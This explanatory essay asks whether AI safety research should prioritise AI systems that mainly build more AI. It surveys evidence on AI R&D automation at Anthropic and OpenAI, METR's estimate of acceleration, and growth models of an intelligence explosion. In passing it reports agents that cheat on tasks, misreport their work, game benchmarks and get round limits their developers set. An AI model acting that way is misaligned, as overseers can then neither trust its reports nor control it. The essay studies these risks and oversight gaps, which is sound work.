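# Should AI Safety Research Give Priority to AI Systems That Mainly Produce More AI?

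## What the question asks

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, error, or the pursuit of goals their developers never intended. For most of the field's history, people did nearly all the work of building the systems it studied. AI companies now give part of that work to AI systems. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, explained the practice to a general audience in its *Technical primer*. The primer describes AI systems that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and that in some projects propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

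AI systems that can produce more AI could also work on medicine, mathematics or cleaner energy, so safety researchers have to decide how much attention to give to systems that mainly produce more AI. Answering that requires first defining "mainly produce more AI" and "priority".

### How a company builds an AI system

Most of the leading systems are language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn a text into a guess about how it continues. Engineers train it in stages. First they have it guess each next word in an enormous body of writing, and after each batch of guesses they adjust the numbers slightly to make the right words more probable. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* noted that models develop sophisticated abilities from this stage alone. Later stages use narrower material, first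 example answers to imitate and then tasks that the network attempts many times while a program, a person or another model scores the attempts. Training makes the network more likely to repeat what scored well. All of this takes compute, meaning computing hardware and the time it runs. Companies use the same supply of compute to test new ideas and to run finished systems for customers.

An agent is a language model that can act. A developer connects the model to tools, such as a terminal for running programs, and the model works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command until the task is done. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how agents changed work there. Until about 2025, staff copied short snippets of code from a chatbot. Coding agents then began to edit whole files, and by 2026 agents were running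 code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents.

The research that leads to a new model runs in a cycle. Someone proposes an idea, such as a different way of filtering the training text, and staff code it and test whether it helps in a small experiment. Ideas that help go into a full training run. Staff then evaluate the new model for ability and safety, and their findings suggest the next ideas. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this labor by job title. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate compute. Research engineers write the code, watch experiments for crashes, look for bugs and assemble data.

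AI was first used in AI development for engineering, where it remains strongest, but its use has spread well beyond that. Language models now filter training data and grade other models' answers on a massive scale, and one workshop participant was using internal AI tools to produce around a thousand new practice environments for training future models. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) lists uses ranging from writing the low-level code that runs on AI chips to completing whole projects, from idea to written paper.

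### Good's argument and the terms that descend from it

The idea that machines might design machines is much older than the technology. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early version in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing a better one. He predicted that an "explosion" will follow, and "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines". The famous version is in his later paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", published in 1965. Good drafted it in 1963 and amended it in May 1964, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

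In the later argument, a machine is ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Near its end, Good's argument leaves open how much better each new machine would be. If every generation gains half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first gain, even if the process never stops. An explosion requires machines to get better at finding improvements at least as fast as the improvements get harder to find. Whether they would is an empirical question, and Good had no data to answer it.

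The 1959 version also assumes that skill at AI research carries over to other fields. Good moved straight from machines that design machines to machines that solve every scientific problem. If he was right, building better AI is the first stage of developing medicines, and the two uses of compute hardly compete. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop found this carry-over self-evident, while others expected each new field to require costly data collection and slow trial and error. If the second group is right, using compute to build better AI may just leave less of it for medicine.

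Several terms in the current debate grew out of this argument. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces further AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is the limiting case, in which AI systems develop their successors without needing human work. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress "into months or less", in the words of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* by GovAI, an AI policy research institute. Either of the last two could happen without the other. Toner and colleagues describe a "fizzle", in which AI takes over more and more of the research but capabilities level off anyway. Progress could also speed up sharply while people still choose the research directions.

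Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) applies it to any process in which an AI system helps modify itself, keeps the changes and continues with the revised version. An agent that edits its own tools and keeps the edits qualifies. AISI reserves the term for full automation. A third usage, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, requires the change to increase the system's capacity to improve, so getting better at some task is not enough. AISI's sense is the most useful here, because under the loosest one a company could claim recursive self-improvement at almost any time. Even in the strict sense, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, what improves can be a whole research operation of agents, automated tests and computers rather than one program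 rewriting its own code.

Capabilities research enables AI systems to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. I. J. Good had the goal of alignment in mind in 1959 when he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

### When is more AI a system's main output?

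Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on the automation of AI laboratories, predicts workforces of a hundred thousand agents whose only objective is to make themselves smarter. Such agents would be a pure case of AI that produces more AI, but existing systems have more mixed purposes.

A coding agent can be used both to produce AI and to do other work. Anthropic sells Claude Code to the public, and its own staff use it to build the next Claude. A customer might use it to build an online shop, and an Anthropic engineer might use it to speed up a training program. Some of the in-house work also does little to produce a new model. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced a class of errors in Anthropic's service to customers.

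AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is harder to place. 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, explains that Google's Gemini model writes candidate algorithms, an automatic test scores them, and an evolutionary search keeps the better ones and tries to improve them. This procedure is not specific to AI. With a scoring rule for a geometry problem, it produces mathematics. Google has also used it to schedule work in data centers, improve chip designs and speed up AI training. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* noted that this includes training the models AlphaEvolve runs on.

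Chip design gives an even clearer comparison. An agent called Design Conductor built a general-purpose processor that can run Linux, and its version 2.0 built a chip for running AI models in 80 hours. *CHIA* (2026), a framework for chip design with AI agents, draws on literature that includes both projects. Toner and colleagues count hardware design as AI R&D only to the extent that it contributes to improving AI, which would include the AI chip but exclude most uses of the general-purpose processor. Even an AI chip may or may not help produce more AI. In *EdgeALM* (2026), an agent wrote the software for a chip that runs existing audio models. Such a chip makes AI cheaper to use, which counts as capabilities research under the definition above, but it does not train a successor.

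Agents can also do alignment research. Anthropic has given Claude agents an open safety problem and let them design all the experiments. If the results hold up, the company uses them in training or supervising later models, so the work feeds back into AI development. Toner and colleagues would exclude much of it, since they define AI R&D as work that improves capabilities. But alignment and capabilities work are hard to separate in practice. Training on human ratings began largely as a way to make models do what people ask, and it also made them far more useful and far easier to sell.

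"Mainly produces more AI" therefore describes a use of a system and not a kind of system. Nobody can read it off the model itself. What one can ask is what share of the system's running time returns to AI development:

share = (running time on tasks whose results go into building, training or testing further AI systems) ÷ (total running time)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company uses a new coding agent only in-house for three months. It runs for 1 million hours, of which 700,000 go to training code and experiments and the rest to billing software and the company website. The share of hours that count as producing AI is 70 percent. The company then releases the agent. In the next three months, in-house use stays the same and customers add 9 million hours, including 500,000 at other firms that build AI. The share is now 1.2 million out of 10 million hours, or 12 percent, even though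 the model is the same.

The example also exposes a weakness of the share as a measure, which fell from 70 to 12 percent while the hours going into AI development rose from 700,000 to 1.2 million. The share shows what a system is mostly for. Anyone worried about how much the system advances AI also needs the number of hours and some idea of what they achieve, because one better training algorithm can matter more than a month of bug fixes. Alignment work should be counted separately within the total. Some results serve several purposes, like the computing capacity that better scheduling frees in a data center. In such cases it is sensible to divide the hours according to where the freed capacity goes.

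Companies could do this accounting, at least for their own use, but outsiders mostly cannot. Toner and colleagues propose the split of R&D spending among staff, agents and compute as an indicator to watch, and note that public evidence on AI R&D automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

### Purpose and place

The test separates the purpose of an AI system's work from the place where the system is used, although people often confuse the two. The work can serve AI development or external goods, meaning results that people value outside AI development, such as medicines, proofs or cleaner energy. Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, whatever the purpose and whether or not the public also has access. AI systems do both kinds of work, both inside and outside the companies that built them.

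| | Purpose: further AI | Purpose: external goods |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Anthropic's engineers have Claude write code for training the next Claude | Google DeepMind runs AlphaEvolve on an open problem in mathematics |
| Public deployment | A start-up rents a coding agent and trains its own model with it | A chemist uses a commercial chatbot to plan a drug experiment |

Figures about where AI systems work are easily mistaken for figures about what they produce. In November 2026, AISI wrote to the British prime minister about AI that builds AI. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German commentary on the letter, highlighted the roughly 30,000 agents that work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. That figure counts agents by where they work, so it doesn't show how many were working on new models.

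The distinction matters for safety because each side raises different worries. Outsiders cannot examine a system that has never been released, even if it is proving theorems. A system whose purpose is to produce more AI has a chance to shape its successor, whether it is at the start-up in the table or at Anthropic. Systems in the top left box raise both worries. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for AI R&D before releasing them.

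### How much of the work people hand over

Purpose and running time still leave out who makes the decisions. An agent that carries out a thousand experiments from a list differs from one that writes the list. In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a scale for this under the title "The Last AI Built by Humans". The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) goes through its five levels:

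- Level 1: the AI system carries out upgrades that people designed.
- Level 2: it diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them.
- Level 3: it decides what the model learns next.
- Level 4: it decides how the model adapts after deployment.
- Level 5: it can redesign the improvement process itself.

The researchers sorted 491 existing papers onto this ladder, placing 75.4 percent at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9 percent at Level 5. The levels record which decisions a method leaves to the machine, so a modest program that rewrites its own search procedure on a narrow task can rank high. A Level 5 paper has therefore not necessarily achieved recursive self-improvement, and sustained gains from one generation of models to the next remain an open problem. Even at Level 5, the roadmap allows people to set objectives, protect the tests, grant access to resources and veto a release.

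A company therefore moves from "using AI tools" to "AI that builds AI" gradually, handing over one kind of decision after another, perhaps in a different order for chip design than for data filtering. By AISI's description, people still decide priorities, even where agents supply ideas. The scale is of little use for measuring speed or quantity. A company with every agent at Level 1 could have automated far more of its research by volume than a laboratory with one Level 5 experiment.

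### Three readings of "priority"

For safety researchers, giving priority to AI that builds AI can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

Safety researchers can study AI systems that mainly produce more AI. A researcher with a year available might choose between examining how agents behave when they write training code for their successors and examining how a medical system behaves in a hospital. Giving priority to the first does not imply approval of that use, just as studying smallpox does not imply wanting more of it. The priority depends on how dangerous the use is, how neglected it is, and whether research can reduce the danger.

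They can also treat it as a tool, as in automated alignment research, where AI agents carry out the alignment research. The issue then is whether the agents do sound work and whether people can tell when they don't. A use of AI could be an excellent tool even if it is quite safe and so of little interest as an object of study. It could also be both dangerous and useful, which is roughly how many people in the field see AI R&D automation.

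The last sense is a claim on AI companies' compute. Compute used by agents working on the next model is unavailable for protein design or for customers. Safety researchers do not control this compute, but they can argue about how it should be used, and companies and governments can act on their arguments. The value of external goods is relevant here, as is the prospect that better AI would later supply more of them.

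The answers don't have to agree. Someone who thinks AI R&D automation is the most dangerous thing AI companies do might study little else, use agents heavily for alignment research because there are too few human researchers, and want the companies to move compute from capabilities research to medicine. Someone who expects AI progress to level off soon might study hospital systems instead and use agents for alignment only where they save money, but still want the same shift of compute because medicines are worth more than another slightly better model.

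## How much AI research is already done by AI

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, while people still decided what to research. It is much harder to say how much of the remaining research work AI systems now do. Outsiders can test released models but otherwise depend on what the companies disclose. In October 2026, the TIME article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a report on the companies' self-improvement work as "a rare look".

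### What AI systems can do in tests

The best-known measure of ability comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the procedure. METR times people on a set of tasks and has each model attempt each task around eight times. It then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

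p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose that h is 12 hours and, to keep the sums easy, that β is 1. The agent then succeeds four times in five only on tasks that take a person 3 hours or less. METR publishes this 80 percent horizon too, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* considers it the better guide to how much work an agent can do without review.

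According to Anthropic's summary of the results, Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024, a year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about 90 minutes, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. The length of tasks that AI can complete now doubles about every four months, down from about every seven.

The measure is running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. In a note of March 2026, METR (2026) described a suite of about 230 tasks from about 80 families, only 31 of which take people eight hours or more. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. Small choices in the analysis also matter at this end of the scale. Capping the length of tasks at eight hours lowers the 50 percent horizon by 10 to 15 percent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons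 of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR also skips some models because it doesn't have enough staff time to test them.

Other benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, have the same problem. In SWE-bench, a model gets a real bug report and must write a fix that passes the software project's own tests. Scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Scores there rose from about 20 percent to near the maximum in fifteen months. Both benchmarks leave out much of research because someone has already decided what needs doing and how to recognize success.

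### Code and productivity at Anthropic

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

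Neither number measures the gain in research output. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When code takes less effort to write, people produce code that they would previously have done without. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, gives this reason for its guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it takes up 30 percent of the week and AI takes over all of it, the engineer can do at most about 1.4 times as much work.

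In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

In February 2026, Anthropic relied on an earlier staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied that the survey was weak evidence because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

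Even a real fourfold gain in staff output would not make AI progress four times as fast, because experiments also need compute and time to run. Estimates of how much faster progress would be differ widely. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls that very hard to believe and guesses that making staff work about five times faster would be enough. By that guess, a real fourfold gain would nearly double the pace of AI progress.

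### Running experiments and choosing the next one

Anthropic gives every new model the same small research task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

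The result is good evidence of progress between models, because the task stayed the same. It doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster, because the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and engineers have already optimized the code for large training runs. The human figure is also only the time a person needs to reach a fourfold speedup, and a person with a month to work might achieve a much larger one.

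Anthropic also tested its models' judgement. The company reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. It then showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's actual choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

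Anthropic selected these moments because the researcher had made a poor choice, which strongly favors the models, since they could often win by suggesting almost any other sensible step. To check this, Anthropic also tested 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

The two results allow a rough estimate for research as a whole. Let q be the share of decisions at which the researcher is about to go astray. The model then beats the researcher at a rate of about

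0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

This exceeds one half only if q is above 0.68, meaning researchers would have to go wrong in more than two out of three decisions. The estimate is crude because it ignores decisions that were neither good nor bad. Still, it suggests that in early 2026 the models were more useful as a second opinion for stuck researchers than as replacements for them. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either number alone, since both models were tested on the same moments.

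Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds in everyday use. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. But a copy of Claude also judges which tasks succeeded, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month as staff learn what to delegate.

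GovAI, citing Anthropic's measurements, reported that the share of R&D work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This figure comes closest to measuring how much of the work AI does, but its level depends on how Anthropic divides research into units of work and what it counts as high-level supervision. AI's share of the value may also be much smaller than its share of the tasks if staff hand over the easiest tasks first.

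### OpenAI's count of agent labor

OpenAI published its own figures in September 2026, which Fortune (2026) called unusually granular. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, agents had run for less total time than humans had worked. The median researcher, ranked by use, was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000 worth.

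An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that runs around the clock counts as three workdays per day, whether or not it makes progress. The figure shows how heavily researchers use agents but gives little indication of how much research the agents get done. OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but noted that its supply of compute had grown a lot too. More compute would allow more experiments even without better agents.

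OpenAI sorted the text that its agents produced by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. The amount of text in every category grew between January and August 2026, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total. This is partly to be expected, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, but it is also consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities.

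Humans also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. METR's tests, in which agents work alone on tasks of similar length, therefore overstate how independently agents work in a real research group. OpenAI nevertheless says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

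### METR's estimate of the overall pace

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure how much AI research had sped up. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

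The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. News reports tended to omit this condition. For example, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

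METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post by a group that forecasts AI progress, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This calculation treats the causes as factors that multiply to 2, with AI contributing 2^0.8 (about 1.74) and everything else contributing 2^0.2 (about 1.15).

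METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Another possible cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fitted these data best, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast. METR's baseline period includes months before and after companies adopted the technique, while the later period includes only reasoning models. Some of the apparent doubling may therefore come from the switch to a technique that people came up with. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a part in late 2025.

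The scores of Anthropic's unreleased internal models make it hard to argue that progress made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that one could argue this from the public models alone.

The main weakness of METR's assessment is that readers cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR itself did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

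Anthropic's reporting gives some reason to want the evidence made public. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

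The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

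### Where AI systems still fall short

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic likewise says Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remains much worse at choosing goals. Anthropic argues that this weakness may matter less than it seems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could do most of the work without having a major new idea. But a company that runs ten times as many experiments still needs someone to choose them well, and Anthropic says its staff already have far more ideas than they can pursue.

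GovAI notes that OpenAI's GPT-6, released in September 2026, could not complete some of the company's research debugging tasks that take experienced researchers hours or days. Agents also sometimes ignore instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done.

Good benchmark scores don't guarantee useful work either. GovAI cites research showing that many code changes that pass SWE-bench would not be accepted into the real software project. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organization's standard for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models in its index of AI capabilities.

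Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, has set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, and hopes to succeed with far less compute than the largest companies use. Its Darwin Gödel Machine, built with the University of British Columbia, keeps a growing collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code. This raised the starting agent's score on SWE-bench by 30 percentage points, more than doubling it. Another Sakana system, ShinkaEvolve, found a better way to spread work among the parts of a language model. A third, The AI Scientist, takes research from an idea to a finished paper, and one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference.

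These results show that a company without enormous compute can automate parts of AI research. But they come from narrow tasks with clear scores, and none of the systems has built a general-purpose language model better than the ones it runs on. Sakana AI also reports that some of its systems changed themselves in ways that passed benchmarks but failed in real use, and that some agents found shortcuts around the limits the company had set.

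### What the companies could publish

Better evidence could come from the fourteen indicators that Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. These would track how far automation has gone, how it affects the pace of progress, and whether people still have oversight. They define oversight as people understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. The quantity to watch is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. AI can widen the gap by producing more work than people can check, or narrow it by helping them check.

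No indicator is enough on its own. A company's spending on compute may rise because agents are replacing researchers, or because it is training a larger model. The indicators are more informative in combination. If AI systems play a growing part in major decisions while people find more and more defects in AI-written work, there is reason to worry.

The table compares some of the proposed indicators with what Anthropic published in *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI in *Research acceleration*.

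| Indicator | What it would help to show | What the two accounts contain |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Many scores, mostly for engineering |
| Staff estimates of productivity | Whether capabilities teams gain more than safety teams | One median for all of Anthropic's research teams |
| AI's role in major decisions | Who is really in charge | General statements that people decide |
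| Researchers' use of their time | Whether people spend the time they save on checking AI's work | No figures |
| Defects in AI-written work, by level of review | Whether people catch the mistakes | No such breakdown |
| Use of compute | How much goes to agents, experiments and training | Some OpenAI data on one type of training |
| Compute as a share of R&D spending | Whether machines are replacing labor | No figures |
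| Actions that AI may take without approval | How much authority AI has | No list |

Chan and colleagues think companies could track several of the missing figures fairly easily, including headcount, the use of compute and compute's share of spending. Measuring defects would take more work, because a company would have to label AI-written code and follow it for months. Some of the data is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect it in confidence and publish totals for the whole industry.

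The most important missing data for deciding where safety researchers should work is a breakdown of how companies use compute. It would show how much of a company's AI labor goes into making models more capable and how much into making them safe. METR planned to check this split at Anthropic, but the company dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

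## Whether AI that builds AI speeds itself up

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast, but the estimate does not show whether progress will keep accelerating. An ordinary tool speeds up work once. For the acceleration to continue, each improvement has to bring the next one sooner, even though researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

The feedback runs as follows:

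1. Agents find an improvement in software, such as a training method that needs half the compute.
2. The company uses it to build a model that is more capable, cheaper to run, or both.
3. The new model goes to work as a researcher, so the same chips now supply more or better research labor.
4. That labor looks for the next improvement.

GovAI focuses on software because a company can use a new model in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. If software alone drives the acceleration, the result is called a software-driven intelligence explosion. Chip design has long had similar feedback, since better chips run better design tools. But people still did most of the designing, so a better tool sped up only part of the work. If AI systems did all the research, each software advance would increase the capacity of the whole workforce.

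That workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ now. GovAI calculates that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) per day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI's compute could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though GovAI allows for a tenfold error in either direction. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's models, and it doesn't account for how well 20 million researchers could divide up the work.

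### More researchers, harder problems

In farming, drug development and computer hardware, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. AI research probably has diminishing returns too. The simplest model of the balance is

A = R^r

where A is the level of software, R is all the research effort so far, and r is the return to research effort. If cumulative effort doubles, software doubles r times. While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, effort grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

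Since R = A^(1/r), each doubling of A requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers do it. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2. With r at 1.9, the next doubling requires 1.44 times as much work but takes 28 percent less time. With r at 0.8, it requires 2.38 times as much work and takes 19 percent more time.

Calculus gives the same result. In suitable units, effort per month after full automation is dR/dt = A. Then

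dA/dt = r × R^(r−1) × dR/dt = r × R^(r−1) × A

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, r × R^(r−1), which equals r × A^(1−1/r). Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−1/r). If r is 1, the growth rate never changes. The table shows three other cases. The last column assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements alone have recently taken to double training efficiency.

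| r | Growth rate after each doubling | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | × 0.84 | Never | Never |
| 1.2 | × 1.12 | About 20 | About 37 months |
| 1.9 | × 1.39 | About 7 | About 14 months |

With r at 0.8, full automation would still bring progress, but after ten doublings the next one would take more than two years.

### Estimates of r

GovAI takes its values of r from Ho and Whitfill's post for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three. The 90 percent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last rules out a loop that fades. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize.

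GovAI calculates from these estimates that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation uses a slightly richer model, in which the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research at any one time. The return r is λ ÷ β. Averaging over the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. A tenfold speed-up takes about 8.5 doublings. GovAI rounds this up to nine, which take 17 months.

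The value of λ is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress 2.6 times. Growth models usually hold λ at 1 or below, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The Oxford University philosopher Toby Ord does the same in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he uses the economists' name for this duplication, the "stepping-on-toes effect". The simple model above corresponds to λ = 1. Keeping GovAI's ratio of 1.39 for r but setting λ to 1 raises the number of doublings to 12 and the time to about 23 months. With λ at 0.5, the same r gives nearly four years. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed also depends heavily on λ.

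GovAI lists several reasons why the true r could be different. Past software progress happened while compute was growing fast, and some of it depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high compute but only small ones at low compute. If compute stopped growing, r would probably be lower than in the historical data. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, and one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. The number of researchers is also only a rough measure, based on how many different authors published in each subfield.

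The calculation also assumes that progress starts at today's pace, but replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI researchers might speed it up immediately. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include this initial jump, along with the returns to research and the distance to the physical limits of efficiency. They estimate a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year.

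### Compute for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI the tests use a lot of compute. If a company had a million new researchers and no new chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run their tests.

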